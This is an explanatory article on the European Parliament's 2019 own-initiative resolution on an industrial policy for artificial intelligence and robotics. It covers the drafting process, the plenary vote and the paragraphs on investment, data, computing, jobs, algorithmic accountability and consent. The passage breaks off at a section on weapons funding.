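# The European Parliament's 2019 resolution on an industrial policy for artificial intelligence and robotics

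## What the resolution is and how it was made

*A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* is a non-binding resolution that the European Parliament adopted in Strasbourg on 12 February 2019. It sets out how the European Union should build and regulate an industry in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. Ashley Fox, a British Conservative, drafted it for the Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE). Its 193 paragraphs cover subjects as varied as coding lessons for young children, graphics chips, pest control and facial recognition.

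Members with different aims wrote the resolution. Some wanted investment, easier access to data and light rules. Others wanted safeguards that individuals could enforce and a European regulator for algorithms. The final text included what both groups wanted, largely for procedural reasons.

### An opinion, not a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all proposals for new laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend and adopt them. A regulation adopted this way binds companies and governments, and courts enforce it.

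The text is an own-initiative resolution (the "INI" in its procedure number, 2018/2088(INI)), meaning that it did not begin with a Commission proposal. In it, the Parliament states its views and makes non-binding requests, mostly to the Commission and the member states, but does not change any law. The formal process ends when the Parliament's President forwards the text to the Council and the Commission, as the last paragraph instructs.

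The Commission normally replies to such resolutions, and Parltrack, a website that compiles the Parliament's records, lists a written response to this one. Algirdas Saudargas, a Lithuanian member who negotiated the text for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), told colleagues that the next Parliament would return to AI more than once and could build on this report, according to the Parliament's verbatim record of 11 February 2019.

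The Parliament can also use a stronger instrument, a formal request to the Commission for a legislative proposal. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, this requires a majority of all members, not just those voting, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. Such requests carry the code INL, which appears on the Parliament's 2017 record on civil law rules for robotics.

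That 2017 resolution was the Parliament's first large text on the subject. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report, was Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg. Members asked the Commission for EU-wide rules on robots, covering ethical standards and liability for accidents with driverless cars. They argued that the EU would otherwise have to follow standards set elsewhere, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017). Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reports a vote of 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, which exceeded the 376 votes needed for a majority of the 751 seats. The plenary rejected the idea of a basic universal income, and Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate.

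Two years later no liability law had followed. A formal request obliges the Commission to answer but not to legislate. In paragraph 132 of the 2019 resolution, the Parliament regretted that the Commission had made no proposal on liability during the parliamentary term. Karmenu Vella, the commissioner who attended the debate, replied that the substance was "very complex" and promised a report for early summer.

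### What the Commission was doing in 2018

By the time the Parliament took up AI again, the Commission had begun making its own policy. On 25 April 2018 it published a strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in which it committed to a European approach and to draft guidelines on ethics. That month most member states signed a declaration promising to cooperate on AI. On 7 December the Commission published a Coordinated Plan, which it had worked out with national governments to align their strategies.

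The Commission asked a High-Level Expert Group, which it appointed in June 2018, to write the ethics guidelines. The group had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society organisations, and its chair was Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. It published a first draft in December 2018. In paragraph 144, the Parliament called for the widest possible uptake of the guidelines, although the group was still revising them at the time of the vote. Vella told MEPs to expect the final version in early April.

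### Six months over who should write it

The Parliament agreed in April 2018 to produce a report on AI. Its committees then argued for six months over which of them should lead. Fox described this to the plenary as "a shameful waste of time". Work began only in October, which left four months to write the report and vote on it. The Parliament could not extend the deadline much because European elections were due in May 2019.

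Committees compete for the lead role because the lead committee appoints the rapporteur and votes on the amendments. Several had a plausible claim to a report on AI. The legal affairs committee had led on robotics in 2017, the civil liberties committee handles data protection, and the internal market committee handles consumer law. The settlement gave the lead to ITRE and attached six other committees to the file. Agence Europe, in *MEPs want artificial intelligence to be 'made in Europe', 'ethical' and 'human-centred'*, said this partly settled the dispute and attributed the resolution's great length to it. One parliamentary source complained to the agency that the message had been lost.

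Only four of the six committees delivered an opinion. The employment and regional development committees never named a drafter, on Parltrack's listing. The others did:

- Bolesław Piecha, from Fox's own group, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), for the committee on the environment and public health;
- Michał Boni (EPP) for civil liberties;
- Dita Charanzová, of the liberal ALDE group, for the internal market;
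- Mady Delvaux, of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), for legal affairs.

Delvaux's appointment gave the rapporteur of 2017 a hand in the text of 2019.

Inside ITRE, Fox negotiated with shadow rapporteurs, the members who follow a report on behalf of the other political groups. They were Saudargas for the EPP, Eva Kaili for the S&D, Caroline Nagtegaal for ALDE and Reinhard Bütikofer for the Greens. Dario Tamburrano represented the Eurosceptic EFDD, and Barbara Kappel represented the far-right ENF. GUE/NGL, the most left-wing group, had no shadow rapporteur, and most of its members later abstained.

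Members tabled 330 amendments in ITRE and 136 to two of the draft opinions. Parltrack credits Saudargas with 70 amendments. Fox tabled 50 to his own draft. In one of the draft's recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give a resolution's reasons, rules "should be modified" to account for AI. One of Fox's amendments removed the word "modified". In the adopted version, the rules "ought to be reviewed, and if necessary modified", which gave something to members on both sides.

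Tamburrano, who tabled 27 amendments, was less successful. He wanted the Commission to study how European welfare systems would have to change if AI concentrated wealth in a few hands, and the Parliament to rethink the link between working hours and income. Neither idea appears in the resolution in that form. The closest passage is a general statement in paragraph 5 that labour market policy, social security and taxation need to be redesigned.

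ITRE adopted the report on 14 January 2019, as the VPH Institute's *A comprehensive European industrial policy on AI and robotics* recorded at the time.

### The vote in plenary

On the evening of 11 February, Fox gave the full Parliament a short presentation of the report, five members spoke from the floor and Vella replied. Parliament passed the resolution the next day by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions.

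The European Parliament's minutes of 12 February 2019 show a single vote on the whole text and no amendments, which was common for reports of this kind. Under the Parliament's rules, a plenary amendment needed the support of a tenth of all members, unless the rapporteur tabled it to take account of new information. A member who liked the passages on investment but disliked the idea of a regulator could not vote on them separately, so the size of the majority is weak evidence of support for any one paragraph.

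The roll call gives the opposition by group:

| Political group | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| EFDD (Eurosceptic) | 15 | 2 |
| ENF (far right) | 9 | 1 |
| GUE/NGL (left) | 8 | 37 |
| Members without a group | 7 | 0 |
| ECR (conservative) | 6 | 1 |
| Greens/EFA | 6 | 0 |
| EPP (centre right) | 3 | 0 |
| S&D (centre left) | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 54 | 45 |

Twenty of the 54 opponents had entered the Parliament for the UK Independence Party. Six Greens, all French, also voted against, breaking with the rest of their group, including Bütikofer. Two opponents, Aldo Patriciello of the EPP and Charles Tannock of the ECR, later corrected their votes to "for", and a third, Stanisław Żółtek, said he had meant to abstain. Such corrections are recorded in the minutes but do not change the result. Four of the six shadow rapporteurs voted in favour, and the other two, Kaili and Kappel, do not appear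 in the roll call.

The roll call does not record members' reasons, but João Ferreira, a Portuguese member of GUE/NGL who abstained, gave his in the debate. He accepted that AI and robots raise productivity but argued that under capitalism the gains go to profits while workers face replacement or more precarious jobs. He said the technology would be better used to shorten working hours for everyone without loss of pay. The resolution contains no such demand, although in paragraph 5 the Parliament asks for the gains to be "broadly shared". Ferreira's argument fits the abstention of most of his group, but it cannot explain the votes of UKIP or the French Greens. Speeches in the debate are also an uncertain guide to how members voted. Notis Marias, a Greek member of the ECR, congratulated Fox on the report on Monday evening but voted against it on Tuesday.

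### A text from many hands

The resolution opens with 37 recitals. The numbered paragraphs follow in six parts, of very unequal size:

| Part | Paragraphs | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Society | 1–13 | Jobs, retraining, malicious use of AI |
| 2. Technological path | 14–53 | Research, investment, public acceptance, data, computing |
| 3. Industrial policy | 54–113 | Seven priority areas, from the public sector to small firms |
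| 4. Legal framework | 114–137 | Single market, privacy, liability, consumers, intellectual property |
| 5. Ethical aspects | 138–180 | Human-centric AI, limits to machine autonomy, transparency, bias |
| 6. Governance | 181–192 | Coordination in the EU, a possible regulator, international work |

Paragraph 193 is the instruction to forward the text. The length of a section is a poor guide to how much change it proposes. Industrial policy takes up 60 paragraphs, nearly a third of the total, but many of them contain no request. The seven on agriculture and food, for example, contain only observations about what AI can do for farming. The proposal for a European regulatory agency would have changed far more if anyone had carried it out, but it takes up a single paragraph in the last part.

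Much of the resolution's wording came from the committees' opinions, and this is noticeable in the text. The recital on robots and doctors began as a short sentence in the environment committee's draft about ethical concerns over the autonomy of robots. Members proposed rival versions. One added legal concerns and patients' data, another the robots' "obvious lack of human empathy", and another the need for a legal and ethical framework. The adopted recital includes all of these. Paragraph 76, on health data, reproduces an amendment to the same draft opinion almost word for word. It keeps the amendment's opening, "Special attention should be paid", although the paragraphs around it begin with verbs such as "notes" or "stresses", whose subject is the Parliament.

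Other passages repeat or contradict one another. A warning that "low-quality, outdated, incomplete or incorrect data" can lead to biased predictions appears in paragraph 39 and, slightly longer, in paragraph 177. In paragraph 78 the Parliament welcomes the 2018 declaration on AI as the work of 24 member states and Norway, but in paragraph 183 it describes all member states as having signed. The lower figure came from the environment committee's draft and was correct on the day the declaration opened for signature; the remaining countries joined over the following months. The Parliament also welcomes the Coordinated Plan "published on 7 December 2018" in paragraph 182 and the "upcoming" plan in paragraph 183, although the plan had been published five weeks before ITRE voted.

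These errors are small, but the problem in the governance part is more serious because it affects what the Parliament was asking for. Paragraph 186 refers to "the proposed oversight mechanism", a name that appears nowhere else in the resolution. It presumably means the regulatory agency, which is first mentioned in paragraph 187. The agency's tasks would include auditing algorithmic impact assessments, in which the operator of a decision-making system studies its likely effects on people before using it. According to paragraph 187, the process for private companies could resemble "the one proposed for the public sector", but the resolution proposes no process for the public sector. The sentence seems to have been copied from another document without the passage it refers to. As a result, the Parliament asked the Commission for a regulator without setting out the procedure on which part of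 the regulator's work would depend.

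## The case for building a European AI industry

Ashley Fox told the plenary that his main objective was "a positive report" that showed the Parliament's willingness to adopt AI and give it the conditions to thrive. He compared AI to the steam engine, which he said took the best part of 200 years to reach its full potential and met great resistance. He expected AI to meet the same resistance and asked members not to become "a Parliament of Luddites", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The comparison implies that if a technology's best uses take decades to appear, lawmakers who judge it by its early faults may block uses that nobody has yet thought of.

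Fox also said that most of the investment would come from the private sector, "not the state or the EU", and that governments therefore had to make their countries attractive to investors. Caroline Nagtegaal, who negotiated for the liberals, warned that China would lead the world in AI by 2030 if Europe did nothing, and she wanted Europe to back its entrepreneurs and "whizzkids". Barbara Kappel of the far-right ENF said in a written statement that the United States made more than half of the world's AI investments in 2018, with $19.2 billion going into start-ups. Michaela Šojdrová, a Czech member of the EPP, pointed out that some member states were already drafting their own rules for autonomous robots, and she called for harmonised rules.

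Together these speeches make a coherent argument for public action. European companies make about a quarter of the world's industrial robots and half of its professional service robots, according to recital E, but Europe lags in patents and investment. Private investors will supply most of the money, though they go where they find researchers, data, computers and tolerable rules, and public policy can help supply all of these.

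The resolution offers poor evidence that Europe leads in AI research. In paragraph 14 the Parliament describes Europe's AI research community as "world-leading" because it accounts for 32% of AI research institutions worldwide, but in recital AF it says that Europe lags behind North America and Asia in AI research and patents. Both statements could be true, since the number of institutions doesn't measure their size or output. That number is especially weak evidence of leadership for a continent with dozens of separate national university systems.

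### Money and researchers

In paragraph 15, the Parliament welcomed the Commission's plan to spend €2.5 billion on AI between 2021 and 2027 through Digital Europe, a new programme for bringing digital technology into wider use. A centre-right amendment, listed in Parltrack's *66 Amendments of Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA related to 2018/2088(INI)*, went further and called the budget that the Parliament had proposed for Digital Europe and the EU's research programme "the absolute minimum". The adopted paragraph follows Fox's amendment, which welcomed the €2.5 billion without asking for more.

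Governments then settled on €7.6 billion for Digital Europe, less than the €9.2 billion the Commission had requested. The programme, as adopted in 2021, gave about €2.1 billion of that to AI. Two years later the EU moved some of the programme's money into semiconductors.

Eva Kaili, the Socialist negotiator, also wanted more investment. Paragraph 26 began as her amendment, according to Parltrack's *89 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2018/2088(INI)*. Its reasoning is that returns on AI projects are very uncertain, so public bodies such as the European Investment Bank should share the risk. Private investors may back projects they would otherwise refuse if a public lender absorbs part of any loss. Paragraph 28 also came from Kaili. It recommends keeping the intellectual property rights to EU-funded research in the EU and in European universities, but this gives a company less reason to put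 its own money into the same project.

The boldest research proposal was a "flagship" for AI (paragraph 22), with an emphasis on language technologies and a human-centric approach. Flagships were the EU's largest research projects, worth about €1 billion each over ten years, and earlier ones covered graphene and the human brain. Within months of the vote, the Commission abandoned its plans for new flagships. The candidates it dropped included Humane AI, whose members later ran a much smaller EU research network. The Commission returned to the idea of one large project in February 2026, when it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The winner will receive support to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

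The Parliament had less to offer on researchers' pay. In paragraph 21, it says that EU researchers earn significantly less than those in the US and China and that this "is known to be" the main reason they leave, but it cites no source. It asks member states to "create attractive conditions" without giving a figure or proposing a measure. Universities, companies and national governments set most salaries, so the Commission could do little about the problem directly.

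### Room to experiment, and a choice of sectors

Fox's side also wanted companies to be able to experiment, and paragraph 32 supports regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests a new product under a regulator's supervision. The firm learns what the rules require before it pays for a full launch, and the regulator sees the risks while the design can still change. One of Fox's amendments added the call for sandboxes specific to AI, with tests in real-world conditions. The AI Act later required member states to set up AI sandboxes.

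Paragraph 60, which came from the centre-right, says public support should focus on strategic sectors that serve the general public and in which EU industry has the best chance of leading the world. This is hard to reconcile with Fox's view that private investors should take the lead, because officials would have to choose which sectors to support. The paragraph also had little effect on the rest of the resolution, in which the Parliament went on to name seven priority areas that cover nearly all of the economy, including the whole public sector, agriculture and small firms in general.

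Health best illustrates the argument. Fox told the plenary that AI and human abilities are more powerful together than apart, and that medicine had shown this particularly well. According to VPH Institute's *A comprehensive industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2018), his draft of November 2018 gave an error rate of 0.5% for human diagnosis combined with AI and 3.5% for doctors alone. Kaili replaced the numbers with a statement that the error rate "tends to be significantly lower", and the Parliament adopted this as paragraph 73, with a footnote to an OECD report.

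The figures appear to come from a 2016 experiment by Dayong Wang and colleagues, who tested software that looks for breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. They measured how reliably a method ranks an image with cancer above an image without it, where 1 is a perfect score. One pathologist scored 0.966, the software 0.925 and the two combined 0.995. Subtracting these scores from 1 gives roughly the draft's percentages, but these measure ranking errors on one task, with one pathologist, not the share of patients wrongly diagnosed. Kaili was right to remove them, but the replacement sentence still makes a claim about all diagnosis, which is far more than the experiment could support.

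Later evidence supports the Parliament's wording better than Fox's. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, as one would expect from paragraph 73, but worse than the better of the two working alone.

In paragraph 77, the Parliament asks for a framework to divide liability for a wrong diagnosis between the doctor, the producer of the technology and the hospital. It also wants to stop doctors from always following the software's advice for fear of being sued if they depart from it. That concern is central to Fox's argument, since a doctor who always defers to the software contributes nothing to the diagnosis. In the 2016 experiment, such a doctor would have lowered the result from 0.995 to 0.925, below what the pathologist achieved without help.

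Elena Gentile, an Italian Socialist, had proposed much of this paragraph in the environment committee. Her version, in Parltrack's *Activities of Elena GENTILE related to 2018/2088(INI)*, also aimed "to ease the position for the patient" in cases of harm, an aim the adopted text omits.

### Data: shared or owned

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, so a company without data cannot compete. Fox and his allies believed that Europe had plenty of data but used little of it. In paragraphs 46 and 47 the Parliament says that data sharing is "well below its potential" and blames reluctance and a lack of common standards. It adds in paragraph 43 that AI products for European users often need local data, particularly for language.

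Members could not agree on how far data sharing should go. In the draft, Fox asked public authorities to make data a common good, and members proposed rival amendments to that paragraph, including one from the Greens' negotiator, listed in Parltrack's *17 Amendments of Reinhard BÜTIKOFER related to 2018/2088(INI)*.

| Version | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Fox's draft | Make data "a common good" |
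| Fox's amendment | Make data "freely available" |
| Kaili's amendment | Make data a common good, while safeguarding privacy and sensitive data |
| Bütikofer's amendment | Delete the paragraph |
| Adopted paragraph 38 | Make *public* data a common good, while safeguarding privacy and sensitive data |

The word "public" matters because the Parliament warns in paragraph 49 that openness can discourage investment in data. Collecting, cleaning and labelling data costs money, and a company that must give the result to its competitors may choose not to do this work. Fox wrote the warning in the same set of amendments in which he asked for data to be freely available. Limiting the common good to public data removes most of the conflict, since taxpayers have already paid for that data. Some conflict remains because the Parliament also asks member states, in paragraph 43, to encourage "open" data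 from private holders. It suggests only "greater market-based incentives" to persuade those holders.

The EU later required manufacturers to share data. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, the user of a connected product has a right to the data it generates. A farmer can obtain the data from a tractor and have the manufacturer pass it to another company, such as one that offers repairs. The manufacturer can charge that company reasonable compensation, and the company may not use the data to build a competing tractor. Those two protections reflect Fox's concern about incentives, but the manufacturer can no longer freely choose whether to share. The Parliament had also asked for clearer rules on data ownership (paragraph 50). The Data Act mostly leaves ownership unsettled and gives people rights of access instead.

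### Computing: open to all, or independent

Training large AI systems takes many specialised chips. In paragraph 52 the Parliament welcomed the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. It said in paragraph 51 that the infrastructure must be open to public and private bodies "based in the Union and elsewhere", under the least restrictive access criteria. But it also said, in paragraph 103, that Europe must invest in its "technological independence" and urgently develop its own data centres, cloud systems, graphics processors and chips.

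The aims of paragraphs 51 and 103 are compatible in principle, since a country can own a computer and still let foreigners use it. They conflict when computing power is scarce and European taxpayers have paid for it. Paragraph 51 follows the logic of open research, whereas paragraph 103 comes from a centre-right amendment about security. Dario Tamburrano, the Eurosceptic negotiator, contributed a related warning in paragraph 59 that foreign companies using AI threatened the "technological sovereignty" of EU citizens.

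The EU has since moved towards independence, at least in its rules on who may use the machines. EuroHPC now oversees 19 "AI factories", centres that offer computing power and free support to start-ups and small firms. On 30 July 2026 it opened bidding for the next step, a set of much larger "gigafactories". Access will go to users resident in EuroHPC's participating states, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Some of those states, such as Norway, are outside the EU, but this is still much narrower than "and elsewhere".

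Each gigafactory should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, according to McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The funding follows Fox's principle that most of the money must be private. The EU and national governments will contribute up to €10 billion for up to seven sites and hope to attract another €20 billion from investors. They will spend their share on computing time, so each operator starts with a large, reliable customer. The European Investment Bank has agreed to advise bidders and may lend to them, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. This role is close to what paragraph 26 asked for. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of the plan, was a member of the Parliament in 2018 and signed amendments to the draft resolution, mostly on funding, skills and data, which are listed in Parltrack's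 *13 Amendments of Henna VIRKKUNEN related to 2018/2088(INI)*.

Most of this is still only planned. Governments had committed only about €1 billion when bidding opened (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026), and most of the public share depends on an EU budget that starts in 2028. EuroHPC had originally planned to open the bidding in February 2026 or later. In November it extended the deadline for one of the two lots to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Even if it still picks the winners early in 2027, its timetable allows them up to 18 months to begin operations.

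Independence in chips is further away. The Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise the EU's share of the world semiconductor market to 20% by 2030, with €43 billion of public and private investment. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors called that target very unlikely to be met and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7%. More than seven years after the vote, Europe is building more of its own data centres, as Parliament demanded in paragraph 103, but the gigafactories will rely on imported processors. To secure their supply, the Commission signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The five largest cloud providers in the EU are also American, according to a Commission report that McNeil quotes.

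### Jobs and who gains

Fox said AI would destroy some jobs and create others, and that Europe needed a workforce with the skills to take the new ones. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the EPP, argued in writing that technology had created more jobs than it destroyed over the past 140 years. She expected about 10% of today's jobs to disappear and at least a third to change, but cited no study. The resolution's main remedy is retraining. Member states should concentrate on the industries that automation affects most (paragraph 2), and companies must invest in their existing staff (paragraph 3).

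This does not answer João Ferreira's complaint that the gains would go to profits, which could happen even if Maydell were right about the number of jobs. Retraining helps workers move to new jobs but does not change how their new employers divide income between wages and profits.

The Parliament accepted part of his point. It says in paragraph 4 that workers should "also enjoy the productivity gains", and its similar request in paragraph 5 began as an amendment by Bütikofer. It did not say how to share the gains. Kaili had asked the Commission to explore a universal basic income, or higher social security for a transitional period in the hardest-hit sectors, but neither idea is in the final resolution. Taxes and social security are largely national matters, so the Commission could have done little with a bolder request.

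Fox's example of the steam engine partly supports both men. The economic historian Robert Allen found in 2009 that British output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to keep pace with output only after 1840. The machines eventually made workers richer, as Fox would have predicted, but too late to benefit many of those who were already working in 1800.

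## The case for rights and safeguards

Eva Kaili, the Socialist negotiator, did not speak in the plenary debate on Fox's report. The best guides to her argument are the 89 amendments she tabled in ITRE, which Parltrack lists, and two studies she requested as chair of STOA, the Parliament's panel on science and technology. Researchers presented both studies to members on 25 October 2018, as work on the report was beginning, according to *Presentation of “a governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency”* (2018), a notice from UnBias, one of the research teams.

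Her argument concerns software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job, medical treatment or a prison sentence. Software that learns from past decisions can repeat the prejudices in them. In *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, one of the two studies, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2019) found extensive evidence of discrimination in courts, credit scoring, advertising and employment. They added that secrecy makes manipulation easier and decisions harder to challenge. Kaili had made a similar point about news feeds at a STOA lecture covered in EU Reporter's *#AI* (2017). If people do not know how algorithms choose what they read, she asked, "how can we judge the quality of these decisions?"

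Human officials have prejudices too, and Castelluccia and Le Métayer accept that software can sometimes help detect those prejudices. This is a reason to compare the software with the people it replaces before relying on it.

Fox and Kaili agreed that AI would spread only if people accepted it, but they disagreed about how to win that acceptance. Fox's draft had called for more training and education, which one of his amendments replaced with "communicating its benefits". Kaili kept the training and education. She also wanted assurances that a system was safe "before any AI system is put into use", while Fox wanted similar assurances "for greater societal acceptance". The Parliament followed Fox on both points (paragraphs 30 and 33), so the resolution treats safety here as a way to win acceptance rather than a condition of use.

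The claim that people will not use AI without strong protections has not held up well for consumer products. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots from late 2022, before most of the EU's AI rules applied. The case for safeguards is stronger where people cannot avoid the software, as when a benefits office uses it to handle applications and applicants have no other office to go to.

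### A refused benefit

Suppose a city uses software to score housing benefit applications for fraud risk and refuses a woman's application because her score is high. Under paragraph 154, the city should have carried out an algorithmic impact assessment before using the software. The paragraph exempts only systems that clearly have "no significant impact on the life of individuals", and being refused help with the rent has a significant impact on an applicant's life.

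Kaili's amendment took this rule almost word for word from Castelluccia and Le Métayer, who suggest that an assessment should examine whether the system's purpose and methods are legitimate, how well it works, and how it fits in with the people around it. It should also cover the risks of *not* using the system, which the resolution does not mention. Kaili also wanted certification, "even mandatory in certain sectors", but the Parliament dropped this.

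An assessment also needs a definition of fairness. In paragraph 177, the Parliament wants algorithms trained on representative data "in order to achieve statistical parity", which usually means approving the same share of applicants from each group. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two districts, and 900 in one and 600 in the other meet the legal conditions. A system that made no mistakes would approve 90% of applicants from the first district and 60% from the second, so it would not achieve parity. To achieve it, the city would have to refuse people who qualify or pay people who do not. Castelluccia and Le Métayer warn that many definitions of fairness are incompatible, so the city would have to choose one and justify its choice.

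After the city's refusal, the woman could rely on paragraph 153, in which the Parliament calls for "a right to know, a right of appeal and a right to redress". Fox's draft already contained the right of appeal. Tamburrano proposed adding redress, and Fox limited the paragraph to decisions that carry a significant risk to a person's rights or freedom or may cause harm. The woman's case would meet that test. The Parliament did not say who should hear appeals, whether a human must decide them, or who should pay compensation.

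Paragraph 158 points to rights she may already have under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The Parliament also says that people can obtain human intervention when a decision "based on automated processing" significantly affects them, but this overstates the law. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so the city could argue that it does not apply if an official signed the refusal. Where legislation authorises a fully automated decision, as it may for benefits, the safeguards depend largely on that legislation. One version of the paragraph in the civil liberties committee, also on Parltrack, would have gone further by giving people a right to "a final determination being made by a person".

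The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened the woman's position. In 2023 it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it heard the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that a complex formula was not enough.

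A Dutch scandal shows why human review can be weak protection. The Dutch tax authority used software that picked out risky claims for childcare benefit and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims received no explanation of the scores. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, although harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm. Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, might not have helped the parents, since officials took part in the decisions. A proper assessment of the software before it was introduced could have caught its use of nationality.

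### Why publishing the code is not enough

Fox and Kaili agreed that publishing a system's source code would do little to remedy secrecy. In a learning system, programmers write the instructions for learning, and the system's behaviour depends on the data. The code of the city's software could be identical whether or not it treated foreign applicants fairly. The Parliament therefore says in paragraph 166 that transparency must extend to data and to automated decision-making. It adds that publication could help people to game an algorithm (167) and discourage companies from developing new code (169).

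Even experts who can see every step of the complete model may be unable to explain a particular result, according to the second STOA study, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019). Outsiders might also be able to work out personal data from the model. According to the study, it is more practical to examine how a system behaves. An auditor could resubmit the woman's application with only her nationality changed and see whether the score moved.

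The Parliament turns to accountability in paragraph 170 because finding a fault does not oblige anyone to correct it. Castelluccia and Le Métayer define accountability as a duty to justify one's actions, with possible sanctions if the justification is inadequate. Kaili and Fox each tabled a version of the study's statement that accountability is the "most important requirement". In the adopted text, the Parliament called it "integral" and named impact assessments, auditing and certification as ways to achieve it.

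The Parliament did not apply this reasoning consistently. In paragraph 67 it asks the Commission to publish all publicly funded algorithms as open source, which would include fraud detection software that people could then learn to evade. In paragraph 75 it says that a person with an AI-enabled medical implant should have the right "to inspect and modify the source code".

The request about implants addresses a real problem. In 2022 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that an American company, Second Sight, had stopped supporting the retinal implants of more than 350 blind people. Access to the code might help such patients find someone else to maintain their devices. But the Parliament does not say whether a modified implant would keep its safety approval, or who would be liable if the change injured the patient. Its 2017 robotics resolution had a more workable idea, which was to make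 manufacturers deposit designs and source code with trusted bodies that could take over repairs.

Fox also argued, in an amendment that the committee left out (number 298 on Parltrack's list), that accuracy can suffer if developers must reject solutions that nobody can explain. He wanted experts to find the right balance. The second STOA study partly supports him, warning that strict transparency rules could limit the use of advanced methods. However, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple, readable models often do as well as opaque ones on structured records such as income and payment history. Fox's objection is therefore stronger for cancer scans than for benefit applications. The Parliament should have kept it, because the resolution calls for both accuracy and explainability without saying what to do when they conflict.

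### Ranking, emotions and manipulation

Kaili wrote the amendments behind both paragraphs on ranking citizens. In paragraph 12, the Parliament says that people should not suffer discrimination because of their rank and should get "another chance". In paragraph 69, it asks the Commission to protect them from ranking systems used by public administrations, like those planned in China. The resolution doesn't define "another chance" or "ranking", which could also describe how cities order applicants for social housing by need or how universities order applicants by exam results. Kaili feared that an authority would use a score from one part of someone's life to punish them in another.

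The passage on "emotional surveillance" (paragraph 13) came from Tamburrano, as his amendments on Parltrack show. It covers programmes that monitor the mental state of workers or citizens, for example through facial or voice recognition. The Parliament calls them "inherently at odds with European values" but does not call for a ban. It did not raise the scientific objection that facial expressions are an unreliable guide to emotion. A 2019 review of research on facial expressions by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry and also scowl for other reasons, so an employer who relied on such software would often misjudge its staff.

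Paragraph 10, on "perception manipulation", is much harder to defend. Kaili wanted penalties when personalised content or news feeds lead to "negative feelings" and a distorted view of reality that might have negative consequences, such as "election outcomes". The Parliament adopted her text almost unchanged. The paragraph does not specify who would be penalised, whether the manipulation must be deliberate, or who would decide whether an election outcome was a negative consequence. Accurate reporting on a war also causes negative feelings, so the penalty's scope depends on how "distortion" is interpreted, and a government could interpret it in a way that targets its critics. Castelluccia and Le Métayer were more cautious and treated the line between manipulation and acceptable influence as an open question.

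Kaili and Fox both wanted people to know when they are dealing with AI, and the Parliament agreed in paragraph 175. It also adopted Kaili's proposal that anyone who produces a deepfake, a realistic synthetic video, must state that it is not original (paragraph 178). That rule makes no exception for films or satire, and it relies on people who want to deceive being honest. A more robust approach is to have the companies that make the tools put a detectable mark in every output.

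### Consent for everything

Kaili said in the Innovation News Network interview *Emerging technologies* that citizens should give their consent and be "in the control" of their data. The Parliament turned this into a strict rule that AI developers should "always" have clear, unambiguous and informed consent (paragraph 129) and that AI applications should not use data from various sources without it (141).

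The GDPR is more flexible because consent is one of six lawful grounds for using personal data. The others are a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests that the person's own rights do not outweigh. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities confirmed that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interests to train AI models.

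Consent would work badly in the housing example. The woman needs the money, so she could not freely refuse. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where a public authority has that much power over a person. People who commit fraud would refuse consent. A system trained only on volunteers' data might also lack the "representative samples" that the Parliament demands in paragraph 177.

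Some of the problems come from editing. Kaili's amendment said developers should guarantee that people are not identifiable, "aside from exceptional circumstances" and then only with consent. The Parliament removed the exception, so paragraph 129 requires developers both to make people unidentifiable and to get their consent. The Parliament also softened paragraph 141, where Kaili had wanted explicit consent, regularly reaffirmed. Full compliance with existing data protection law, which the Parliament asks for in paragraph 128, would have been enough.

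### Weapons, consciousness and the off switch

Paragraph 27 calls for two funding bans, both from Kaili's amendment 116. In the first, the Parliament urges the Commission "to not allow EU funding for weaponised AI". It does not define the term, which could mean a drone that chooses its own targets or software that helps a ship detect incoming missiles. The EU later applied a narrower ban to the European Defence Fund, worth about €8 billion for 2021–2027. The fund supports military AI but excludes lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control.

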